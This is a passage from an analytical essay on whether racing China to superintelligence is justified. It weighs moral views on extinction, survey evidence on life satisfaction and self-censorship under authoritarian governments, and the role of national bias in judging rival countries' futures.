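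Johann Frick also denies that lost future lives are what makes extinction wrong. He argues that humanity has value in itself, which gives people a reason to preserve it, much as they might want to preserve a species. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), Beard and Kaczmarek object to an assumption about merely possible people that they find in the work of both Frick and Finneron-Burns.

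If survival is enough, then on Frick's view any government that kept humanity going would preserve what matters. Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, points out that failing to postpone extinction matters terribly if the future would be a utopia but not if it would be a dystopia. He uses this contrast against the utilitarian view, since a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia. The contrast also counts against the idea that survival is enough. If humanity is valuable because people can reason and direct their own lives, a dictator who took away that ability would destroy much of humanity's value even while keeping the species alive.

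### How people judge extinction in experiments

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about his three outcomes. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by asking participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Participants who put them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Those who chose the last two thought extinction was uniquely bad.

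Each participant saw one of five versions. In the control version, the catastrophe killed people and the future wasn't mentioned. In the second it killed zebras, and in the third it made people sterile. The fourth reminded participants that survivors could recover and have a long future. In the fifth, humanity would live in a utopia without war or depression unless it died out. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

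| Version | UK public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People whose main cause is reducing existential risk (71) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long future | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit was right that most people judge near-extinction to be almost as bad as extinction. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focus on the victims, since fewer people make this judgment when the catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them. Most of the British results held in the American sample, although the difference between the sterilization and control versions was not quite statistically significant.

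The results don't show that people would agree with Parfit if they thought harder. Participants may have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted, and half of the British participants still disagreed. In a separate survey, 183 Americans were asked whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better. Their answers averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral 4, which puts the average respondent nearer to Narveson than to Bostrom.

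The last two rows are the most useful to compare when thinking about rival governments. Fewer participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the future would be long than when it would be long and wonderful, so the quality of the future mattered to many of them. Fewer would probably judge extinction uniquely bad if survivors faced a permanent dictatorship, but Schubert and colleagues didn't test that.

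A later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), found that 66 to 70 per cent of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Asked to rank eight issues by importance, Americans put preventing extinction sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. The median American thought that the risk this century was 5 per cent and that it would have to reach 30 per cent for preventing extinction to be society's top priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

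Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. When participants were first asked about a risk to a city of a million people, the median risk of extinction that they said would make it the top priority fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But neither this question nor 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value had a significant effect on how they ranked extinction against other issues. People may give weight to things that expected value calculations leave out, such as the claims of those who are suffering now. Few participants seem to hold a strict person-affecting view, though, since the loss of all human progress and a duty to future generations were among the reasons they endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad.

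### The verdict of each view

The last column gives the added risk that a race could justify in the usual example.

| View | A rival-led future compared with extinction | Added risk worth accepting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longtermist, with R at 0.99 | Far better | 0.3 points |
| Only people now alive count, present lifespans | Much better, unless most lives become worse than death | About 4 points |
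| Only people now alive count, ageing cured for all, permanent regime | Much better | About 4 points, plus 0.7 for each year saved |
| The same, but the rival withholds the cure | Better | About 23 points |
| Future misery counts and future happiness never offsets it | Possibly worse, and so is one's own side's future | Depends on who would cause less misery |
| People compared one for one | Possibly worse than the deaths of everyone now alive | No common scale |
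| Only free lives have value | Equally bad | About 34 points |
| Rights limit what governments may do | Not the deciding question | None without the consent of those at risk, except for very small risks |
| The survival of humanity matters in itself | Much better, if people can still direct their lives | Close to none |

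## What life satisfaction under authoritarian governments shows

The calculation that counts only people now alive assumed that a dictatorship would reduce its new subjects' wellbeing by a fifth. Surveys are a rough check on that guess, because billions of people already live under authoritarian governments and many of them tell interviewers that their lives are going well. If most people in China or Saudi Arabia are glad to be alive, people in a future run by a similar government might be too, and that future would be far better than extinction. Delaney's forecast that the Communist Party's average subject would be fairly well off fits this reasoning. But the reasoning holds only if people answer the surveys honestly, the surveys include those who suffer most, and future rulers have the same reasons as present ones to keep people content.

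### How people rate their lives

Subjective wellbeing is how people rate their own lives and feelings. In the Gallup World Poll, people imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them on step 10 and the worst on step 0, then say where they stand. In the World Values Survey, they rate their satisfaction with their life as a whole from 1 to 10. Questions about daily feelings cover whether people laughed, enjoyed themselves, worried, or felt sad or angry for much of the previous day.

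*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, ranks countries by the ladder because ladder scores are more stable than reports of daily feelings. Each score averages three years of answers, usually from about 1,000 people per country per year. For 2023 to 2025, China ranks 65th of 147 countries with 6.07, between Japan (6.13) and South Korea (6.04), which are both richer and democratic. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and the United States are practically tied at 6.82. China's score has risen a great deal since 2006–2010, while the scores of most Western industrial countries have fallen.

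The ladder doesn't mark the neutral point, below which a life is not worth living. Step 0 is the worst possible life, which many people would consider worse than no life at all, so the neutral point is probably somewhat above step 0. In the table, the value of a life is its distance above the neutral point, scaled so that the average American life has a value of 1.

| Country | Ladder score | Neutral point at step 0 | At step 2 | At step 4 |
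| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Viet Nam | 6.43 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| China | 6.07 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Russia | 5.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Afghanistan | 1.45 | 0.21 | −0.12 | −0.91 |

The average Chinese life is worth between 11 and 26 per cent less than the average American one, depending on the neutral point, so the assumed loss of a fifth is about the right size. But Americans are also much richer, and the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from government and how much from money.

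China does much better in other surveys. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks second for world's happiest people* (2023) reported that 91 per cent of people in China called themselves happy in a 2023 Ipsos poll, the highest of 32 countries. The average across the 29 countries in Ipsos (2026) was 74 per cent. RADII's *China Tops Ipsos Global Happiness Ranking, but Some Citizens Disagree* reported that many Chinese internet users didn't believe the 2023 result. The ladder and Ipsos results for China can both be accurate, since someone on step 6 of a ladder might well say "rather happy" if asked for a simple answer. But the difference shows that a country's rank depends heavily on the question.

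### Separating government from income

China's own history is a partial test of how much income matters, because the same party has ruled throughout. *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues, 2012) found that satisfaction fell and then recovered, with no overall gain and perhaps a decline, although consumption per person grew about fourfold. The poorest people did worst. In 1990, 65 per cent of them reported high satisfaction, compared with 68 per cent of the richest, according to IndustryWeek's *Economic Growth Sows Unhappiness in China*. By 2010 the figures were 42 and 71 per cent, according to a University of Southern California summary of the research. State firms had laid off millions of workers in the 1990s, and many lost the housing and health care that came with their jobs.

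The first of these surveys took place a year after the army killed protesters in Beijing. If about two thirds of people were truly satisfied at that time, national politics has a limited effect on how most people feel about their lives. But respondents may have been careful about what they told interviewers.

Easterlin and colleagues point out that satisfaction in the formerly communist countries of central and eastern Europe followed the same U shape. East Germany is the best-documented case. Interviews there for Germany's national household panel began in June 1990. Satisfaction dropped over the next year as factories closed, then recovered during the 1990s but stayed below the West German level. The panel didn't measure how satisfied East Germans had been under the dictatorship, because by June 1990 the Wall had fallen and they had voted in a free election. Helliwell and colleagues report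 that most of the 21 countries where satisfaction has risen by a full step or more since 2006–2010 are in central and eastern Europe, and Czechia now scores the same as the United States. The region also became much richer.

To compare countries at similar incomes, Helliwell and colleagues use 2,365 yearly averages from 155 countries and estimate how the ladder score varies with income, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, generosity, perceived corruption and freedom. These factors together explain about three quarters of the variation. With the others held constant, a doubling of income goes with a rise of only 0.2 steps. A 40-percentage-point fall in the share of people satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives goes with a drop of 0.62 steps, as much as if the country had become eight times poorer. If the share who see widespread corruption also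 rises by 50 points, the score is another 0.33 lower.

If an authoritarian victory did both of these things to a country at the American average, life satisfaction would fall by 0.95 steps, about a fifth of the distance from 6.82 to a neutral point at step 2. The fall would be 14 per cent of the distance if the neutral point were at 0, and 34 per cent if it were at 4. The 40 and 50 points are invented, so this only shows that the assumed fifth is consistent with a fairly severe loss of everyday freedom.

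But people can be satisfied with their freedom to choose their job, home and spouse in a country without elections, so a dictatorship that left private life alone might lower their life satisfaction by much less than 0.62 steps. Helliwell and colleagues also warn that happier people may feel freer, so the figures may not measure the effect of freedom. Inglehart, Welzel and two colleagues reached a similar result from the World Values Survey in 2008, finding that happiness had risen most in countries where people had gained a sense of free choice.

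### Answers people are afraid to give

Someone who fears the government may tell an interviewer that everything is fine. Political scientists can measure this with a list experiment, which hides each person's views. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, ran several in China in 2018 with 1,602 internet users. They asked one group how many of four things they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. A second group saw the same list with the central government added. Respondents gave only a number, so nobody could tell which items they trusted. If the first group trusted 2 items on average and the second group 2.77, the difference would imply that about 77 per cent of people trust the central government.

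The real figure was 76.7 per cent, while 90.4 per cent of the same people said they trusted it when asked directly. The table gives the results of this and other list experiments in China. The earlier survey by the political scientist Wenfang Tang, which Nicholson and Huang use for comparison, was nationally representative and conducted face to face in 2012–13.

| Survey | View | Asked directly | By list | Gap in points |
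| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tang | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Supports removing the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg 2018) reports gaps of 16 to 22 points across four measures of support for the regime. Nicholson and Huang cite a gap of 25 points from the published version of that study and 28 from another team. These estimates differ partly because the samples differ, and online respondents in China are younger and better educated than the population. List experiments are also imprecise. For local government, Nicholson and Huang's margin of error is so wide that the share of people who actually trust it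 could be below half, and the gap of 5 points could be due to chance. They conclude that most Chinese people trust the central government, though fewer than say so, and that the public is more critical than direct surveys suggest.

Concealment also varies with how frightened people are. Jiang and Yang (2015) studied a national survey that coincided with a political purge in Shanghai in 2006. After the purge, people in Shanghai expressed much more support for the authorities, while the study's measure of their actual support fell.

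All of this evidence concerns political opinions, and no list experiment appears to have tested whether people under authoritarian rule also hide how satisfied they are with their lives. The closest evidence is from Africa, where *The autocratic trust bias* (Tannenberg 2017) uses more than 140,000 interviews from 36 countries. At the end of each interview, people said who they thought had sent the interviewer. In Guinea, 56 per cent of those who thought the government had sent the interviewer said they trusted the president "a lot", compared with 31 per cent of the others. In democratic Ghana, the two groups differed by only 4 points. But when asked how much they trusted their neighbours or relatives, people who suspected the government answered like everyone else, even in the more autocratic countries.

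That is some reason, though not a strong one, to believe what people say about their own lives, since the topic seems more like questions about neighbours than questions about presidents. Tannenberg didn't test life satisfaction, and people who thought the interviewer was independent may have been careful too. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, point out that researchers usually assume, without testing, which questions are politically sensitive. In a country whose ruling party claims credit for prosperity, saying that life is bad could sound like a complaint about the party. Nicholson and Huang also found that people who reported high life satisfaction overstated their trust in government more than others did. Nicholson and Huang had expected this because comfortable people have more to lose, but some of these respondents may simply have given cheerful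 answers to both questions.

People also misreport their happiness when they don't live under a dictatorship. Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024), in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, asked participants in online surveys how happy they would feel after events such as a breakup or a promotion, and what they would tell a survey. The two answers often differed. People expected to report less happiness than they would feel after some events, but to report almost accurately after others. If living under a dictatorship changes how people report their happiness, as these events did, comparisons between countries could be wrong in either direction.

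Concealment would have to be very large to overturn the main result. Suppose that 28 per cent of Chinese respondents, the largest gap any of these teams found for political questions, place themselves three steps too high on the ladder. China's true average would then be about 5.2. With a neutral point at step 2, most lives in China would probably still be well worth living, and the average one would be worth 0.67 of the average American life instead of 0.85. Applying this lower ratio to everyone the regime would newly rule would raise the break-even risk for people now alive from about 3 points to 7.

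### People who expect little

A list experiment can't detect a person who is sincerely satisfied because he has stopped wanting what he can't have. Philosophers call preferences that have changed in this way adaptive. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their contentment is a bad measure of how well they are doing. One of his examples is a survey taken after the Bengal famine of 1943, in which widowers complained about their health far more often than widows, who were probably worse off.

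The ladder is especially prone to this problem because each person decides what the best possible life would be. Someone who has never imagined criticising the government in public may leave that freedom out, so his step 7 may describe a worse life than a Dane's step 7.

There are limits to how far people adapt. Afghanistan's score has fallen by almost 2.7 steps since the 2013 World Happiness Report, and Helliwell and colleagues put the average for Afghan women at only 1.26. These women live under one of the most repressive governments in the world, and despite any fear or lowered expectations, they rate their lives as terrible. Afghan answers may be franker than Chinese ones because the Taliban can't watch people as closely as the Chinese state can. But the Afghan case still makes it hard to dismiss every satisfied answer from a dictatorship as the result of fear or lowered expectations.

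Whether adaptation is a reason to value a life less depends on what makes a life good. If only feelings matter, the contentment of someone who has adapted to having little should count in full. Sen thought that what people are able to do and be also matters. On that view, a dictator who taught children to expect less could raise the ladder score without improving anyone's life.

### People missing from the average

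Gallup's interviewers don't visit prisons or detention camps, and no survey can include the dead. The ranking also leaves out whole countries, among them North Korea, Eritrea and Turkmenistan. The authoritarian states with good data are therefore mostly the ones that let foreign researchers in, and these probably treat people better than the rest. The high Gulf scores cover all residents, and most people living in the United Arab Emirates are foreigners who chose to move there and can usually go home. Their answers are poor evidence about life under a government nobody could leave.

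Including the missing prisoners would hardly change the national figures, however. Researchers have commonly estimated that China detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. If a million people were all on step 0, adding them would lower China's average of 6.07 by about 0.004. The average barely reflects persecution because it spreads the suffering of a small group over 1.4 billion people. Someone who adds up welfare may accept this, as Delaney did when he called the persecution of minorities tragic but small in scale, though anyone who believes in rights won't think that a comfortable majority makes up for persecution.

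Mass death can cause a larger loss, which does not show up in later surveys because survivors may rate their lives as highly as if nobody had died. Estimates of how many people died in China's famine of 1959 to 1961 vary widely. At 30 million deaths, with 30 years lost each, the famine took 900 million years of life. An average of about 700 million people lived under Mao for 27 years, or roughly 19 billion years of life, so the loss was about 5 per cent. The famine may be the deadliest in history, and famines on this scale would need to be much more common than they have been to make such rule as bad as extinction for those alive.

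### Rulers who no longer need their subjects

A ruler with advanced AI might neither need his subjects' work nor fear their revolt, so he could lose the practical reasons present rulers have to keep people content. Oil states, which rely little on their citizens' work, are the closest existing case, and their life satisfaction scores vary widely. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait all score above 6.5, but Algeria scores 5.7, Gabon 5.2 and the Republic of Congo 4.5. Rulers who don't depend on their people's labour may therefore treat them well or badly. Differences in oil income per person explain part of the variation, and a regime with superintelligence would presumably be rich.

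Even generous authoritarian governments spend partly because they fear revolt. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced well over $100 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. AI police that could put down any uprising would remove that pressure. China in the 1990s is also a warning. When state firms no longer needed so many workers, the life satisfaction of the poorest fell by more than 20 points over two decades, even though the economy was growing quickly and the Party still had reason to fear unrest.

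On the other hand, even a slightly generous ruler could make everyone comfortable. Suppose nine regimes in ten would give their subjects lives like those in China today, and the tenth would give them lives like those in Afghanistan. With the neutral point at step 2, the average life would be worth 0.75 of an American one. If half of the regimes did the latter, it would be worth 0.37. Surveys can supply the two outcomes in this calculation but not their odds, because no government has yet been able to make everyone comfortable with so little generosity.

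There is fairly good evidence that most ordinary lives under existing governments are worth living. If future rulers are about as decent as present ones, an authoritarian-led future therefore looks much better than extinction for the people in it. But this is almost no evidence that R is close to 1 on a longtermist view, because the ladder measures only how satisfied people are, not how many more people there could have been or what they could have achieved.

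The life satisfaction ladder also has a maximum score. Everyone in a common-sense utopia might report that score, and so might a dictator's contented servants, so no survey using the ladder could detect how much better either future could have been.

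## National bias in judgments about rival countries' futures

Surveys can't measure how good either future could become, so anyone who estimates R has to rely on their own judgment of the two governments. Most people who make this comparison live in Western countries. Delaney, who prefers an American lead, asked himself whether his view was only a product of his circumstances. He isn't American, but he has plenty of American friends and has spent more time in the United States than in China.

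Parochial bias is a tendency to favour one's own group, here one's own country, just because one belongs to it. It can be a preference or a mistake. An American may know that a Chinese-led future would treat people just as well as an American-led one and still want America to win, because she cares more about Americans. Or she may care about everyone equally and wrongly believe that Chinese rule would be much worse. Better evidence could correct the mistake but not the preference.

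Suppose two rival countries each have a tenth of the world's people, and the winner's citizens get lives worth 1 while everyone else gets lives worth 0.8. Someone who cares about everyone equally finds the two futures equally good, so R is 1 and winning the race isn't worth any added risk. Someone who gives each compatriot ten times the weight of a foreigner gets an R of about 0.9 and, in the usual example, would accept about 2.9 percentage points of added risk. Someone who cares about everyone equally but wrongly believes that R is 0.8 would accept 5.6 points.

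Many moral views allow some partiality towards compatriots. But a preference for Americans can't support Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, because that claim has to be true for Brazilians and Kenyans too.

Mistakes are likely too, because people who grew up with modern Western values tend to see them as progress, as Forethought pointed out. They may also overlook what got worse, since pointing it out often means defending a view that is now unacceptable. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would have over a billion people, and someone who wants as much happiness as possible might count today's smaller families as an enormous loss. Factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900, are another change for the worse that people may overlook. So when Delaney observes that most recent moral progress began in the West, he is partly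 using a Western measure of progress.

### How strongly people favour their compatriots

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an online experiment with 18,411 people. Each participant made 12 choices, each with a different partner, who was a compatriot, someone from another country, or someone of unknown nationality. For each choice, both people had 10 units of money and decided how many to give to the other. Every unit given was worth two to the recipient. If both gave everything, each would end up with 20, but each could do better by keeping their own units.

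Participants gave more to compatriots than to other people in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average gap was 0.22 standard deviations. If gifts were normally distributed, a gift to a compatriot would be larger than a gift to someone else about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if nationality made no difference.

| Country | Average share of units given away | Extra given to compatriots (standard deviations) |
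| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 36% | 0.38 |
| Taiwan | 43% | 0.22 |
| Hong Kong | 38% | 0.06 |
| Japan | 34% | 0.16 |
| United States | 48% | 0.23 |
| All 42 | 41% | 0.22 |

The Chinese gap is larger than the American one, but Romano and colleagues found that how strongly people favoured compatriots varied little between countries. It varied about ten times as much between individuals within a country, and neither the rule of law nor religion predicted it. According to *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, this suggests that people can favour their own state whether it is a superpower or politically fragile. American and Chinese observers should therefore both expect to be biased.

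The experiment is better evidence of preferences than of mistakes. Participants expected compatriots to give more, and those who expected this tended to favour them more, but the expectation was reasonable because compatriots did give one another more. The favouritism came from wanting to help compatriots rather than to hurt foreigners, though Romano and colleagues warn that this game isn't ideal for detecting a wish to do harm. Most of the choices involved imaginary money, but the results were about the same for participants in Brazil, India and Poland who played for real money.

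### Whether a Chinese longtermist would agree

One test for bias is to imagine a Chinese longtermist who has the same evidence as an American one. Suppose the American thinks a Chinese-led future is worth half as much as an American-led one, and the Chinese longtermist thinks the reverse. Averaging their judgments values both futures at 0.75, so R is 1. If the Chinese longtermist instead rates the two futures equally, the average R is 0.75 and the break-even risk falls from 15 points to 7. If she agrees with the American, R stays at 0.5.

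Panickssery argues in *China Derangement Syndrome* that the fear that China will overthrow other governments is unfounded. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700. China spends 1.7 per cent of its GDP on its military, compared with 3.4 per cent in the United States. A Chinese longtermist could use the same figures to argue that an American lead is the real threat.

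Commenters on the essay replied that China has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam since 1949, and that a country could conquer much of the world by attacking one neighbour at a time. China's navy has also been too weak for distant wars. Panickssery raises a version of this last objection, noting that a European in 1895 might have dismissed the United States because it had almost no army, though Americans were dismantling his empire soon afterwards. The objection is strong because countries often become more aggressive when they can, as the United States did. China's past restraint is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with a decisive lead.

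Other parts of the case against China would still hold from a Chinese viewpoint. A Chinese longtermist could agree that a ruler nobody can remove may make his mistakes permanent, and she could apply this to an American president as easily as to Xi. Nationality also doesn't determine which future a person prefers. Wei Dai leans slightly towards a Chinese-led future despite his family's history with the Party.

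Averaging two people's views is fair only if both are equally free to say what they think. A philosopher in Beijing who concluded that an American lead would be better would take a serious risk by publishing that view, so the published views of Chinese scholars may make the disagreement look larger than it is.

### All under heaven

A Chinese longtermist might also start from a different idea of a good world order. The best known is *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", an ancient concept that the philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences revived in a 2005 book. His model is the Zhou dynasty, which began about 3,000 years ago when a small kingdom overthrew the much larger Shang. The Asian Review of Books' *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance* explains that the Zhou had to govern states whose combined strength far exceeded their own, so they set up a system in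 which states gained more by joining than by staying out, and depended on one another once they joined.

In Zhao and Debray's *Tianxia*, Zhao describes a modern version in which every nation would belong to one system and members would care more about reducing hostility than about getting the most for themselves. A change would count as an improvement only if everyone gained at once. Economists usually require only that somebody gains and nobody loses. If two countries went from 10 each to 30 and 10, the change would meet the economists' standard but not Zhao's. A move to 12 each would meet both.

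Under the system Zhao proposes in *All under Heaven*, states would keep their sovereignty, but a world authority would decide questions that affect all humanity, according to a review of the book. In the Berggruen Institute's *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us From Global Chaos*, Zhao calls for a universalism that includes all civilizations. He doesn't want to make Chinese values universal.

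Someone who followed Zhao would not favor a Chinese victory the way the American view favors an American one, because if either country won a race and dominated the other, hostility would remain and one side would gain at the other's expense. She would probably prefer something closer to Plan A, in which the two governments develop AI under joint controls.

The French philosopher Régis Debray, a friend of Zhao's, doubts that such a system could avoid having a master. He asks what language its constitution would be written in, who would choose its judges and where its capital would be, and suspects that a Pax Sinica would replace the Pax Americana. Zhao answers that there would be no king because "the system itself is king", and compares it to Switzerland, whose president has so little power that some citizens can't name the person in office. But this answer describes the result he hopes for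 without explaining what would stop the centre from gaining power.

Other critics are harsher. Callahan (2008), in *Chinese visions of world order*, concludes that tianxia would update imperial China's hierarchy. *Whither Chinese IR* quotes Hun Joon Kim's argument that neighbouring peoples never submitted to China voluntarily, and that their apparent consent was the effect of Chinese power. Hopwood-Phillips (2025), in *Why "All Under Heaven" is Wrong*, objects that China promises only to avoid acting immorally by its own standards, not to avoid domination. He cites Tibet's long resistance to assimilation and notes that Xi has made "all under heaven as one family" part of the language of Chinese foreign policy.

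Chinese scholars are among the critics. The historian Xu Jilin wants a universalism that isn't based on Chinese norms, and Ge Zhaoguang has criticised the muddled history in tianxia theories. Even some of Zhao's Chinese supporters think his idea is beautiful but see no practical way to achieve it, according to The China Story's *Tianxia 天下*. By contrast, Xiang (2023), in *Tianxia and Its Decolonial Counterparts*, sees important similarities between Zhao's system and the world without racial hierarchy that thinkers in the global south have imagined.

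Debray's questions also apply to the West, which he says has long presented its own interests as universal. Supporters of an American plan to protect freedom everywhere through uncontested power would have to explain who writes the rules and who appoints the judges.

### Culture or institutions

A judgment is more likely to be prejudiced if it depends on what Chinese people are like than if it depends on how their government works. Delaney compared China with Taiwan to argue that the problem is the system of government. Such comparisons are a poor way to judge national character, though. In the 42-nation experiment, participants in Taiwan gave away more than those in mainland China, but participants in democratic Japan gave away less than either.

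Some of Delaney's other reasons have more to do with culture. He mentions that longtermism, utilitarianism and effective altruism are more prominent in the West, and that China came last of 24 major countries in charitable giving, at 0.03 per cent of GDP compared with 1.44 per cent in the United States. He is right to give the charity figures little weight, because they also reflect incomes, taxes and the Chinese state's control over private charities. Preferring the country where one's own philosophy is popular is similar to preferring one's own people. He makes a much better argument when he says that a few leaders who never have to listen to anyone are unlikely to correct their mistakes, because this would apply to leaders from any culture.

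This argument supports whichever country has fair elections and independent courts when it builds superintelligence. It would apply equally well to Japan or India, and it would stop supporting the United States if American leaders used AI to avoid elections.

### The same acts by one's own state

Another check is to ask whether one would judge an act the same way if one's own government did it. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, written by a citizen of a country allied with the United States, applies this check to the common objection that China already uses AI for repression. It replies that the American government has used AI in wars the writer considers illegal and has been open to using it for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also cites a Gallup poll in which both countries had negative net approval around the world. The writer would still probably be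 happier with an American victory, but is now much more ambivalent than before.

Foreigners often see this double standard more clearly. A Russian emigrant commenting on Panickssery's essay pointed out that Anthropic had drawn a red line at mass *domestic* surveillance. When he said he didn't want Americans to watch him either, several Americans told him he should mind it less.

The check can also confirm a judgment. During the Second World War, the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. Americans who condemn that have good reason to condemn the detention of perhaps ten times as many people in Xinjiang, and doing so is not prejudice. Congress apologised for the internment and paid the survivors in 1988, more than 40 years later. This was possible because Americans could publicly accuse their own government. The Chinese government does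 not allow its citizens to do the same over Xinjiang.

### Whether to assume that a Chinese lead would be worse

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a writer who is neither American nor Chinese asks whether anyone has justified this assumption and what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. American politicians seldom explain why they assume this. In *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, Elgan (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Bauschard calls Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

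Some critics think the fear of a Chinese lead in AI serves a purpose. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting it in advertisements and congressional hearings. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* connects it to a long history of American hostility towards Chinese people. Liu and Widder's *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) compares the alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 to the panic over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. This explains why many people believe a Chinese lead would be terrible, and makes the belief's popularity poor evidence for it. The belief could still be true, since companies can also profit from true claims.

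People who answered the non-American writer gave better reasons. One argued that Chinese secrecy would make it harder for the world to learn of accidents and reckless decisions, and that American courts, journalists and voters could stop someone who tried to seize power with early AGI. Another replied that the top AI companies in both countries publish little, so they are about equally opaque. A third expected the Chinese Communist Party to share wealth more fairly than American billionaires would. The reply was that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters can change their country's direction every four years.

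The same discussion raised a more practical objection to the comparison. People's decisions more often affect whether China gets AGI 3 to 6 months after America or 6 to 12 months after, and rarely settle which of the two countries gets it. Racing would then gain America only a slightly longer lead, which may change w very little.

There is also an argument that distrust of the Party should make people less afraid of a Chinese lead. The writer who tried to judge both states by the same standard points out that rulers obsessed with keeping power have a strong reason to stop an AI that might take it from them. China has turned down advanced American chips, and its courts have protected some workers whom AI might replace, so it may be more willing to slow down. But the writer also worries that officials would be afraid to report a problem, as at Chernobyl. This argument is about p, not R, so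 it could be right even if Chinese rule would be far worse.

Fear of one-party rule is not in itself prejudice against Chinese people, many of whom share it. In 2008, more than 300 of them signed Charter 08, a manifesto calling for elections, independent courts and an end to one-party rule. Liu Xiaobo, who helped write it, received an 11-year prison sentence and died in custody. Many of the people arrested after the 2019 protests in Hong Kong had also wanted elections. In Nicholson and Huang's list experiment, most Chinese respondents did not support ending the presidential term limit. A Westerner who dismissed this fear as a Western concern, out of respect for Chinese opinion, would be ignoring what many Chinese people think.

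Overcorrecting for bias is also a bias, and it can lead to large losses. Suppose that the race in the usual example adds 5 points of risk. Someone who believes that R is 0.5 when it is 0.95 will race and lose 0.036 of the value of their own side's future. Someone who believes that R is 0.95 when it is 0.5 will refuse to race and miss a gain of 0.09. If the race adds 10 points, the first mistake loses 0.086 and the second misses a gain of 0.045. Which mistake is worse depends on the added risk, so people who suspect themselves of bias should recheck their reasons one at a time instead of just moving R towards 1.
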